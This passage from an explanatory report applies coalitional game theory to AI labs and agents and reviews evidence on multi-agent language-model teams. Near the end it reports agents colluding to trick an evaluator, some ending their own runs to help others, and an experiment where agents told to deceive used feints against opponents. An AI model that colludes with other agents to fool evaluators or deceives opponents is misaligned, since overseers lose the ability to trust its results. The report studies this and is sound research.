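A government or other funder may want to keep the grand coalition together even when the core is empty. It can offer a payment $\Delta$ on the condition that the grand coalition stays together, which gives the members $v(N) + \Delta$ to share. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, define the cost of stability as the smallest $\Delta$ that makes the core non-empty.

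In the three-lab game with a bonus of 0.2, the labs need 1.5 to satisfy every pair but earn only 1.2 together, so the cost of stability is 0.3. In the original four-lab example, the two pairs need 18 and the grand coalition earns 15, so the cost of stability is 3. A subsidy of 0.3 would secure a total of 1.2 in the three-lab game, where the likely alternative is a pair worth 1. In the four-lab example, a subsidy of 3 would keep the labs in a project that earns 3 less than they would earn as two pairs.

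The cost of stability is at least the total worth of the best structure minus $v(N)$. In the four-lab game, it equals that difference. In the three-lab game, the grand coalition is the best structure, so the difference is zero, but the cost of stability is still 0.3 because every lab could join either of two competing pairs.

Bachrach and colleagues also proved several upper limits for a game with $n$ parties:

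| Type of game | Cost of stability is at most |
|---|---|
| Any game | $n$ times the largest worth of any coalition |
| Superadditive | $(\sqrt{n} - 1)\,v(N)$ |
| Superadditive, with worth depending only on size | $v(N)$ |

The theorem for the last type of game states a limit of $2v(N)$, but its proof gives the tighter limit of $v(N)$. The proof shows that a total payout of $2v(N)$ is always enough, and the coalition earns half of that itself.

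The general limit is high because the parties may gain nothing by working together. If every coalition is worth 1, including each party alone, the grand coalition has only 1 to share. Each of the $n$ parties has to get 1 to stay, so keeping them all together takes an extra $n - 1$.

Even in a superadditive game, the payment can exceed everything the grand coalition earns. Suppose seven labs can form seven teams of three, each able to complete a project worth 1. Every lab belongs to three of the teams, and any two teams have one lab in common, so two projects can never run at once. Each team must receive at least 1 in total, or it will leave. Adding up the seven teams' demands counts every lab three times, so the labs need $7/3$ between them. They earn only 1, so the funder has to pay $4/3$. The upper limit on the payment in a superadditive game with seven labs is about 1.65, and in larger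 examples of this kind the payment grows roughly in line with $\sqrt{n}$.

A funder could pay to stabilise a different coalition structure instead. The parties need the same total under any structure to keep every group from leaving, so the funder would pay that total minus what the parties earn under the chosen structure.

| Game | Structure | Labs earn | Labs need | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
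| Three labs, bonus 0.2 | All three together | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| | A pair and one alone | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| | All apart | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Four labs | Two pairs | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| | All four together | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| | All apart | 12 | 18 | 6 |

The most productive structure is therefore always the cheapest to stabilise, as Bachrach and colleagues point out. A funder who only wants the labs to stop switching partners should pay for the grand coalition only if it is efficient. Paying the four labs 3 may still be worthwhile if a single project would benefit the public by more than 3, because the labs' earnings don't include that benefit. Bachrach and colleagues leave games with outside effects to later research.

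Sometimes the cheapest way to keep a bloc together is to pay someone outside it. Suppose a funder wants labs A and B to remain a pair in the three-lab game with no bonus. Lab C can offer either of them almost 1 to switch, so if the funder pays only A and B, each must end up with 1. They earn 1 between them, so the funder has to add another 1. The funder can spend half as much by paying C 0.5 to work alone. A and B can then keep 0.5 each, and no two labs can do better by forming a new pair.

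A funder might also be able to charge labs for leaving. *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (2023) shows that when the core is empty, finding the cost of stability is equivalent to finding the smallest charge per departing member that would prevent anyone from leaving. With a bonus of 0.2, three labs that share 1.2 equally get 0.4 each, or 0.8 for any two. A pair that left would earn 1, but charging each departing lab 0.1 would reduce that to 0.8, leaving the pair no better off. Paying all three labs 0.1 each to stay would also remove the gain from leaving, but it would cost the funder 0.3. If the charge works, nobody leaves and the funder pays nothing, but the funder needs the power to collect the money from a lab that has left.

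## Whether agreements can be enforced, revised and paid for

Coase's followers and critics disagree largely about whether parties can change a deal after signing it. His followers expect parties to renegotiate any deal that leaves possible gains unclaimed, while most results against this view assume that a coalition can never change once it has formed. Ray and Vohra analyze several of the same games but let the parties renegotiate. This removes some of the failures to capture those gains but creates a few new ones.

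### Admitting the third lab later

In the three-lab game with a bonus of 0.2, two labs form a pair and shut out the third if agreements are permanent. Now suppose a coalition can change its agreement whenever all its members consent. A and B still form a pair first and share 1 between them, but then they can approach C. C can't lure A away with a better offer, because A needs B's consent to leave. C can bargain only over the 0.2 it would add. If the three labs split that equally, A and B end up with about 0.57 each and C with about 0.07.

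So everyone joins in the end, as Coase's argument implies. Some of the gain is lost, though, because the labs earn only 1 until the latecomer joins the pair. A founding partner gets more than eight times as much as the latecomer, so labs that foresee this will hurry to be in the first pair.

Seidmann and Winter proved in *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation* (1998) that renegotiation always produces the grand coalition if parties can keep bargaining after carrying out an agreement. Hyndman and Ray found in *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements* (2007) that bargaining must end at an efficient structure in any game where coalitions don't affect outsiders, even if the parties' behaviour depends on everything that has happened so far.

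Their result requires the parties to have a little goodwill, meaning that they like to see others gain when they lose nothing themselves. In an example from Ray and Vohra, four parties are worth 3 together, two particular pairs are worth 1 each, and every other group is worth nothing. The two pairs form, for a total of 2. Any party could then propose the grand coalition, but whoever refuses will demand the whole extra 1 for itself. Nobody gains by proposing, so the parties may stay in their pairs. A party with a little goodwill would make the proposal anyway, which is enough for the grand coalition to form. Ray and Vohra point to experiments in which people showed at least this much goodwill.

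### Deals that last one period

These results don't cover the free-rider game, which has outside effects. In that game, each of the three parties gets 12 under full cooperation, but when departures were permanent, one party left and got 16, while the other two stayed together and got 7 each.

Suppose instead that every deal expires after one period. If one party leaves, the other two have a reason to split up, because they get 6 each instead of 7 for only one period before all three return to full cooperation. The leaver gets 16, then 6, then 12 for ever. By staying it would get 12 throughout. If $\delta$ is the value now of a payoff of 1 next period, staying is better when

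$$12 + 12\delta > 16 + 6\delta,$$

which means $\delta > 2/3$. Chander's argument for breaking up to bring the leaver back works with temporary deals, because the leaver can return and has every reason to.

But it depends on the numbers. Ray and Vohra raise the leaver's payoff from 16 to 19 and change nothing else. Leaving now gains 7 at once and loses 6 a period later, so it pays however patient the party is. Someone leaves, the other two split up, all three rejoin, and someone leaves again. The three structures take turns, and each party's average payoff is

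$$\frac{1}{3}\left(12 + \frac{19 + 7 + 7}{3} + 6\right) \approx 9.67.$$

Permanent free-riding would have been better than this, averaging 11 per party. All three parties can foresee the cycle, but whoever gets the chance to leave still gains by leaving.

An agreement that lasts until all its signatories agree to change it would stop the cycle, since nobody could leave alone. But it wouldn't remove the advantage of staying out at the start. If the party outside gets 16 and the two in a pair get 7 each, all three can sign a new agreement and share the extra 6 equally, for payoffs of 18, 9 and 9. The total is efficient, but the party that stayed out gets twice as much as each of the others.

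In *Efficiency in face of externalities when binding hierarchical agreements are possible*, Heitzig (2011) found that layered agreements, in which a coalition can itself sign a deal with others, can help the parties reach efficient outcomes despite externalities.

### The failed partnership

Requiring consent can also trap people in a bad deal. Ray and Vohra describe three parties, A, B and C, any two of whom can become partners. A is a poor partner, and B and C are good ones.

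| Structure | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All apart | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A and B together | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A and C together | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B and C together | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose A and B formed a partnership that has gone worse than they expected. Both would now gain by separating, and so would C. But once B is free, B and C will form a partnership and A will get nothing. If A is patient, it would rather keep its current payoff of 5 forever than get 6 briefly and then 0, so it refuses to release B.

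B and C could promise not to become partners. Ray and Vohra doubt that A could enforce this promise, because A would have given up its only contract with B. The nearest equivalent in business is a clause that stops a departing executive from joining a rival, and such clauses usually expire.

Money works better here. B and C together gain 15 per period by becoming partners, and A loses 5, so they can easily afford to compensate A. But A will want the money in advance. If a payoff next period is worth 0.95 of one now, A's loss of 5 per period is worth 100 today, and B and C may be unable to raise that much.

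Payments don't always lead the parties to make a beneficial trade, though. Gomes and Jehiel (2004), in *Dynamic Processes of Social and Economic Interactions*, give an example in which B owns an asset that is worth 6 to B and 7 to A. B should sell it to A, who can pay, but B knows that A would resell it to C, whose ownership would leave B worse off by 3. B therefore keeps the asset.

### Payments that become ransoms

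Upfront payments can even break up an arrangement that was working. Suppose three labs earn 6 each when they are apart. If any two join, they earn 5 each and the third earns nothing. Without upfront payments, the labs stay apart, which is best for all of them.

With upfront payments, A and B can join so that C will pay them to separate. Separating would raise the total from 10 to 18. If each lab is equally likely to make the next offer, the three share this gain of 8 equally on average. A and B each get the equivalent of $5 + 8/3 \approx 7.67$ per period, up from 6 before they joined, and C gets 2.67. A and B have to go through a bad period first, but this is worthwhile if $\delta$ is above 3/8.

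That calculation assumes that the labs stay apart once C has paid. But any two of them can form another pair and demand another payment, and they will. Ray and Vohra, who take the result from Gomes and Jehiel, call these payments ransoms. The labs would stay apart if each payment also bought a binding promise not to form another pair.

Patience makes this worse. In Gomes and Jehiel's voting example, three legislators choose among four policies by majority. One policy gives each of them 1.6. Each of the other three gives them 1.5, 1 and 0, with a different legislator getting 0 each time. Legislators who care mostly about the present adopt the best policy and keep it. Patient legislators, with $\delta$ at 0.9, cycle through the other three policies for ever and average 0.83 each, because two of them are always willing to give up something now to put the third where it has to pay.

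A party with no stake in the outcome can also profit. Gomes and Jehiel consider three parties who get 1 each if they stay apart. If two of them form a pair, those two get 2 each and the third gets −2. They then add a fourth party that never joins anyone and doesn't affect the others' payoffs. When the fourth party gets to make a proposal, one of the others will pay it to propose a pair that includes the payer, for fear of being left out. A broker that arranges deals between AI agents could earn money in the same way.

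### When the outcome ends up efficient

The ransom game went wrong because two labs could leave the best structure without C's consent and make C worse off. Gomes and Jehiel turn this into a general condition. They call an efficient structure free of negative externalities if no group can move away from it, in one step or several, and harm a party whose consent the group didn't need. When such a structure exists and upfront payments are possible, patient parties always end up in an efficient structure. When none exists, at least some ways of choosing who makes proposals lead to cycles or inefficient outcomes.

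The table gives the conditions for deals that the parties can revise by consent. "Efficient" describes only the final outcome, because the parties may lose something before they reach it.

| Outside effects | Further conditions | Where patient parties finish | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The slight goodwill described above | Efficient | Hyndman and Ray |
| Yes | The grand coalition can give everyone at least as much as any other structure does | Efficient | Hyndman and Ray |
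| Yes | Upfront payments, and an efficient structure that nobody can leave at another's expense | Efficient | Gomes and Jehiel |
| Yes | Three parties, no upfront payments | Efficient from at least one starting point | Hyndman and Ray |
| Yes | Four parties, no upfront payments | Inefficient from every starting point in some games | Hyndman and Ray |

In the rows with outside effects, the parties respond only to the current situation, not to past conduct. The second row covers the free-rider game, including the version with 19, because the grand coalition has 36 to divide and the alternative yields 33. It also covers any game in which the contract-copying reply works. The failed partnership falls in the fourth row. It began with a bad deal already signed, which the three parties would never have reached from any other position.

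Gomes's *Multilateral contracting with externalities* (2005) reached a similar conclusion for coalitions that can grow but never shrink. It found that patient parties reach an efficient outcome if the grand coalition is efficient. If the grand coalition isn't efficient, a large loss can remain even when bargaining has almost no cost or delay.

The most useful of these results for designing an agreement may be that the starting point has no lasting effect when parties are patient and can make upfront payments. Gomes and Jehiel conclude that reformers should focus more on the rules for changing an arrangement than on where it begins. Under a rule that nobody can leave without everyone's consent, an efficient agreement automatically meets their condition. Getting parties to accept such a rule is difficult because it removes the threat to leave, which some of them use in bargaining.

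Making agreements expensive may also help. *Costly Binding Agreements* shows that transaction costs can produce an efficient outcome where free agreements don't. The three-lab game with a bonus of 0.2 illustrates one way this might happen. Suppose an agreement costs 0.6 to draw up, however many labs sign it. A pair is left with 0.4 and all three with 0.6, which is 0.2 per lab either way. If the cost is any higher, the grand coalition has more per lab than a pair, so everyone joins. But the three labs are then left with less than 0.6 in total, while two of them could have had 1 if agreements were free.

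### When nobody outside enforces the deal

In the work covered so far, a court or something like it enforces every agreement. Governments often have no such authority above them, and neither do AI developers in rival countries. *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2025), a preliminary paper, studies a bloc whose agreements have to be self-enforcing. The bloc also wants to influence outsiders, as countries in a climate agreement might want non-members to cut emissions.

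Suppose a bloc of labs promises an outsider five years of cheap computing if it runs expensive safety tests this year. The members can agree at their next meeting to drop the promise and keep the computing. The outsider isn't at that meeting and has nothing to bargain with once it has run the tests, so it doesn't believe the promise. Threats fail for the same reason if carrying them out would hurt the members at all. Miller and Watson show that if the bloc renegotiates every period, it can motivate outsiders only with payments made before the next renegotiation. A bloc with fewer chances to renegotiate can make credible promises further ahead.

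Members can still keep promises to one another, because each has a say in any new deal. In Miller and Watson's model of emission cuts, the bloc uses this ability to pay outsiders to make larger cuts. An outsider cuts its emissions more than an otherwise identical member does, and ends up worse off than that member.

This complicates the case for flexible deals. A bloc that can easily revise its agreement can admit a latecomer when there is something to gain, but until then it will have a harder time convincing the latecomer of anything.

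### Programs that read each other

AI agents might be able to enforce agreements without a court by showing one another the code that makes their decisions. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could do better by replacing only its own program.

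The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect. If each player instead submits a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, both cooperate. A player who switches to a different program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects, so neither gains by switching.

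*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's theorem, which holds for any number of players. Programs can sustain any payoffs the players could produce, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold it to. In the free-rider game that minimum is 6. Each party can submit a program that joins the other two if their programs match its own, and otherwise stays alone. A party that tries to leave gets 6 instead of 16. The two left behind would prefer to stay together for 7 each, but their programs have already committed them to splitting up. Chander and Tulkens had to assume this reaction in the gamma-core.

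However, the theorem only rules out changes by one player at a time. In the three-lab game with a bonus of 0.2, programs can sustain an equal split of 0.4 each, because a lab that changes its program alone ends up with nothing. But A and B can still agree to replace both their programs, form a pair and take 0.5 each, so letting programs read each other's code does not solve the problem of an empty core.

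Being able to show one's code also doesn't stop a party from committing first, because it makes a refusal to cooperate as believable as a promise to cooperate. Tennenholtz's players submit their programs at the same time. But if A can publish a program that stays alone whatever happens, and B and C read it before writing theirs, their best reply is to form a pair, and A gets its 16. That outcome is also a program equilibrium, since everyone gets at least 6.

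### Making the programs less brittle

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile. If two programmers write the same rule with different variable names, their programs will defect against each other. Researchers have tried two ways around this.

One approach is for each program to look for a proof that the other will cooperate. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs up to a certain length. It never cooperates with a defector, because a sound proof can't have a false conclusion. It does cooperate with a copy of itself if the length limit is high enough, even though each copy's choice seems to depend on the other's. Suppose a short proof existed that both copies cooperate. Both would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if this statement has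 a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and the copies find it.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checked results of this kind with Lean, software that verifies proofs. The results cover only two players. Cooper and colleagues doubt that the method suits today's AI, because it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

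The alternative is to run the other program and see what it does. If both programs did this, each would simulate the other simulating it, without end. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, two such programs run about nine nested simulations on average before one cooperates outright.

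With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 1.8 more on average. After ten levels there are about 357 simulations, and the process may never finish. If a program instead simulates only one of the others, chosen at random, the result can leave it unable to determine which one to punish. For example, if B defects in the simulation, B may be at fault or may be punishing C.

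Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation remain. Each simulated program receives a shorter piece of the sequence, so the simulation has to end. The programs can then sustain almost all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem, for any number of players. Without shared randomness, simulation can't sustain all of these outcomes.

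### What language models do with each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could play such games. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. Newer models would probably score higher, but the test is easy because the opponent never reacts.

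Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, all running the model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. After each of ten rounds, the agents could read the opponent's last program and write a new one. Some agents were told simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents, and they were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't score much higher than the agents they played. This is modest evidence that readable code limits cheating between two agents. The agents had no third party to join or leave out, so the experiment doesn't show which blocs would form.

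Even two agents that can read each other do not always cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier study in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, did not settle on cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues varied how much programs could learn about each other. With more information, programs could sustain more cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperative programs did better in simulated evolution. These were small programs, not language models. Duclaux and colleagues see the result as a warning for AI systems that are meant to check one another. Designers of such systems should restrict what the systems can find out, as Drexler also recommended.

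They also mention a case that their theory doesn't easily explain. In 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others, which seems irrational for an agent that cares only about its own result. If agents are willing to make such sacrifices, theoretical models that assume self-interest will underestimate how much they cooperate.

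### Contracts and merged goals

Agents could sign contracts that software enforces, instead of relying on each other's code. In the free-rider game, each party could put down a deposit of 5, which it would lose by leaving. A party that left would then get 11 instead of 16, which is less than the 12 it gets by staying. Agents that learn by trial and error wouldn't have to understand anyone's intentions, because they would get less by leaving. The method works for any number of parties, but only for those that sign. A party that never puts down a deposit can still stay out and get 16.

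Gomes and Jehiel argue that if parties can sign contracts covering all their future moves, they will reach the efficient outcome immediately. Someone proposes a contract that everyone prefers to having no deal, and withdraws it if anyone objects. This seems too optimistic about the first step, because in the three-lab game an organiser does better by signing one partner first and approaching the third lab later. A long-term contract with that partner makes the plan safer.

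They also show that parties can do without long-term contracts if a proposer can attach a separate threat to each refusal. Everyone accepts, because anyone who refuses alone will suffer the worst move the others can make. But the threats fail if the parties receiving the offer can agree to refuse together, and the cycles and ransoms return. AI agents that organise as quickly as Krier expects would have little trouble refusing together, so easy communication could bring back the inefficient outcomes he hopes it will prevent.

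Merging goals, as Dai proposed, goes further than any contract and works for any number of AIs. But a merger is also the strongest way for a bloc to commit first, which is why C got such a small share when A and B merged in the three-lab game.

Developers could build a joint system from the start instead of separate systems designed not to fight. Torges (2021) suggests in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that a joint system would be better for the world, but that developers have at least weak reasons to prefer separate ones. He also argues that developers shouldn't leave the problem to their AIs, because developers are better placed to solve it than more far-sighted successors would be.

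A merger also depends on the AIs being able to check the new system's goals. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested models on reading short Python programs, and even the best model misjudged about one in eight. A merged AI would presumably be a large neural network, which nobody can yet read the way they can read a program.

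## Whether AI agents produce more together than apart

Most of the coalition worths so far have been made-up numbers. Researchers can estimate the worth of a coalition of AI agents by giving the same tasks to one agent and to a team, then comparing how often each succeeds. The agents in the tests below are language models that share their owner's goal, so they have nothing to bargain over. The results therefore indicate what a group can produce, but not whether self-interested agents would stay in it.

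A team's higher success rate isn't enough to make a game superadditive, because its members could be working on separate tasks instead. Suppose an agent alone solves 40% of tasks and a team of three solves 60%. The team does better than a lone agent if there is only one task, but if there are plenty, three agents working separately solve 1.2 tasks on average in the time the team takes to solve 0.6.

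### Six kinds of work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5. They compared a lone agent with four kinds of team, usually with three working agents. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and the system joins their outputs without checking them. In a centralised team, an extra agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

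The table gives average success rates on the six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, for three of the five designs.

| Benchmark | Work | Lone agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 56% | 62% |
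| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Decentralised teams scored slightly higher than a lone agent on BrowseComp-Plus (35%) and WorkBench (66%). Across all team designs and benchmarks, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench had only 20 tasks each, so differences of a few points on them mean little.

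Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a lone agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the evidence is weaker than they claim. The threshold comes from a formula, fitted to all 260 results, in which extra agents help less as the lone agent's success rate rises. Once they allow for having only six benchmarks, this effect is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). The lone agent's success rate remains significant by itself, but that mainly shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

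Three newer models do fit the pattern on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The formula was less successful at choosing a design. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three models, but the hybrid team wasn't best for any of them.

### More computation or more cooperation

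A team usually runs its models more often than a lone agent, and extra attempts can raise accuracy even without cooperation. Kim and colleagues say they gave every design the same computing budget, but their settings allowed a lone agent 10 steps, three debating agents 27 between them, and the three workers in a centralised team 45 between them. In practice, a centralised team took about 28 turns per task and a lone agent about 7.

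In the Finance Agent results, a centralised team scored 28 percentage points higher than a lone agent. Independent agents scored 20 points higher than the lone agent, even though they never exchanged a message. The other 8 points could come from cooperation, but the centralised team also took more than twice as many turns as the independent agents.

A cleaner test compares a debate with a simple vote among the same agents before they talk. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) does this using data from Choi and colleagues (2025) on 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A majority vote among five agents was right 74.7% of the time before they debated, but their answer after debating was right only 71.5% of the time. Debate therefore did better than a single answer but worse than a vote without discussion. It also takes more computation. If questions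 and answers are equally long, five agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as 20 separate answers.

Discussion can correct agents that are wrong, but it can also mislead agents that are right. Let $p$ be the share of agents that are right before a round, $a$ the chance that a wrong agent becomes right, and $b$ the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. The round changes the share by

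$$(1-p)a - pb,$$

which is negative when $p > a/(a+b)$. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the limit is 75%. Agents that start at 60% rise to 66%, but agents that start at 80% fall to 78%. This could explain why teams help less when a lone agent already does well, though the formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same however many of the agents are right.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed nine published studies. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than a single model given repeated attempts or a matched budget, and they did better in only one of the nine studies.

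In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and each of five team designs the same limit on thinking tokens, at limits from 100 to 10,000. They tested four models (Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. The table shows average accuracy for the single agent and three of the teams.

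| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Team working in sequence | Debate | Team with separate roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, neither one agent nor a team could reason usefully. At 1,000 the lone agent was ahead, but by 10,000 two of these teams had almost caught up. Debate did better than the lone agent in some cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions and a limit of 5,000, debate scored 47.0% and the lone agent 41.9%, although asking the lone agent to analyse the question more fully first raised its score to 45.5%. The lone agent generally used fewer tokens than the teams under these limits, so the comparison didn't put the teams at a disadvantage.

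Studies that give teams and single agents equal computation still disagree about which does better. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) also matched computation and found that teams beat single agents when each method used its most efficient settings. The best design was a mixture of agents, in which models read one another's drafts and combine them. A team has more settings to adjust than a vote does, such as the number of agents and rounds, so a badly tuned team may waste computation.

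### Work that splits into parallel parts

Financial research gives the strongest evidence for teams. A lone agent searched the news, then company filings, then other sources, and often didn't get far enough with any of them. In a centralised team, different agents researched regulatory news, filings and business operations, and a coordinator combined their findings.

Whether a team is superadditive depends on how many questions need answers. A lone agent could attempt four questions in the 28 turns that a centralised team typically uses on one. It would answer 1.4 of them correctly on average, while the team would have a 63% chance of answering its one question correctly. This comparison is approximate because the turn counts are averages over several kinds of work. A firm with many equally important questions should therefore keep its agents apart, but a firm about to buy a company may care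 enough about a single question to use a team.

Being able to divide the work doesn't guarantee even this kind of gain. Kim and colleagues also consider fixing software divisible, but all four kinds of team did slightly worse at it than a lone agent.

Kim and colleagues looked for a best team size by testing up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. Talking takes up more of the work as a team grows. They estimate the total number of turns for $n$ agents as

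$$2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724},$$

or about 51 turns for five agents and 157 for ten. They fitted this formula mostly to small teams, so the figure for ten is a projection. With a fixed budget, they expect each agent to have too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports an optimal team size of about eight agents for developing apps. This is the size at which each agent used the fewest tokens, not the size that produced the best apps, and total token use kept rising as the team grew. Neither result establishes a best team size for parallel work in general.

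### Steps that depend on one another

Teams did worst in PlanCraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a lone agent looks up the recipe, puts the stone in the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting. Every team design had a success rate 39% to 70% lower than a lone agent's.

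This is a clear loss, but only for one way of running a team. The copying argument implies that three agents could match the lone agent's score by letting one of them do all the work. Kim and colleagues' designs didn't allow this, so a team's owner can use their results to see which designs to avoid, but not to estimate the most that the agents could achieve together.

Tran and Kiela make a similar argument for the lone agent. In a team, some agents see only messages that others wrote after reading the full material. A lone agent with the full material could write those messages to itself, so it can do at least as well if it makes perfect use of everything it reads.

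Real models don't make perfect use of what they read, so Tran and Kiela tested what happens when the text is damaged. They gave Qwen3-30B a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens and replaced some of the text's tokens with random ones. The lone agent was still ahead with 30% of the tokens replaced, but a team working in sequence was clearly better with 70% replaced. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the lone agent stayed ahead.

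Splitting up a very long chain of steps can also help. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a system that completed a million-step task without error by treating each step as a separate subtask. An agent that made one mistake in every 100,000 steps would complete a million steps without error only about once in 22,000 attempts. It would succeed about 90% of the time if it made one mistake in every 10 million steps. Splitting the task therefore helps if an agent makes fewer mistakes when it has less to read at each step. The evidence suggests that dividing short sequences like those in PlanCraft hurts performance, but dividing very long ones may improve it.

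### Different skills or private information

If every agent has read the same material, messages can't give them new information, although they may help the agents use what they have. Agents with private information can also pool it. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. One agent, or two who share what they saw, can only guess, but all three together can always answer correctly. If a coalition has worth only when it can answer without guessing, this game is superadditive, and the grand coalition also has the highest worth per member.

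Real agents may not share or use information well enough to get this benefit. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested one openly available model on Hidden Profile tasks, in which each agent has different evidence and the right answer becomes clear only when they combine it. Agents that debated did better than separate agents that had a smaller budget, but worse than a control group whose messages had the wrong content, and worse than picking one of the four answers at random.

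There is less evidence about differences in skill. Kim and colleagues mixed models in 13 teams on BrowseComp-Plus. The centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while the decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. Most of these teams combined a strong model with a weaker one from the same company, so they are a poor test of teams in which each agent can do something the others can't.

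Agents can also complement each other by making different mistakes. Tran and Kiela compared a lone agent with a team of agents working in sequence on 1,175 questions, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The lone agent got 33% right and the team 29%, but at least one of the two was right on 39%. A perfect method for choosing between their answers could therefore add 6 points to the lone agent's score. Tran and Kiela didn't build such a method, and generating the second set of answers would still take extra compute.

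### Choosing a small sufficient team

Extra agents often cost more than they add, so a system can try to include only those a task needs. *Internet of Agentic AI* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) proposes a way to do this across a network of organisations that each run their own agents. The organisation with the task lists the capabilities required and first looks for partners among its direct neighbours. A team qualifies if it includes that organisation, has every listed capability, and earns enough to pay its members' costs. If several teams qualify, the system chooses the one requiring the least total effort. If none does, it extends the search to the neighbours' neighbours, and so on up to a set limit.

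One example is a patient's visit to a clinic, which requires five capabilities: reading forms, interpreting scans, diagnosing, checking insurance and advising the patient. In a simulated network of 40 organisations, the search found no team among the clinic's direct neighbours, but it found a team of three when it extended one link further.

| Member | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Clinic | Reading forms, advising the patient |
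| Second organisation | Interpreting scans, diagnosis |
| Third organisation | Checking insurance |

The team's work was worth 8.25 and cost 4.51, leaving 3.74 to share. The other 37 organisations could add nothing the task required and remained free to form teams for other tasks. Teams became smaller when Yang and Zhu gave each agent more capabilities. The simulation assigned these capabilities at random and used formulas for costs and quality, so it shows how the selection works but not how well real agents would perform.

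The method may miss the most productive team because it stops searching at the first distance where any team qualifies, even if a better one is further away. It also minimises effort instead of maximising what is left after costs. A team that cost 5.50 and earned 10 would leave 4.50 to share, but the system would prefer a cheaper team that required less effort, even if that team left less to share.

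*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes choosing the team with the highest net value. For a team $C$, this is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q - \lambda_2 L - \lambda_3 R - \lambda_4 D\right] - \sum_{i \in C} c_i,$$

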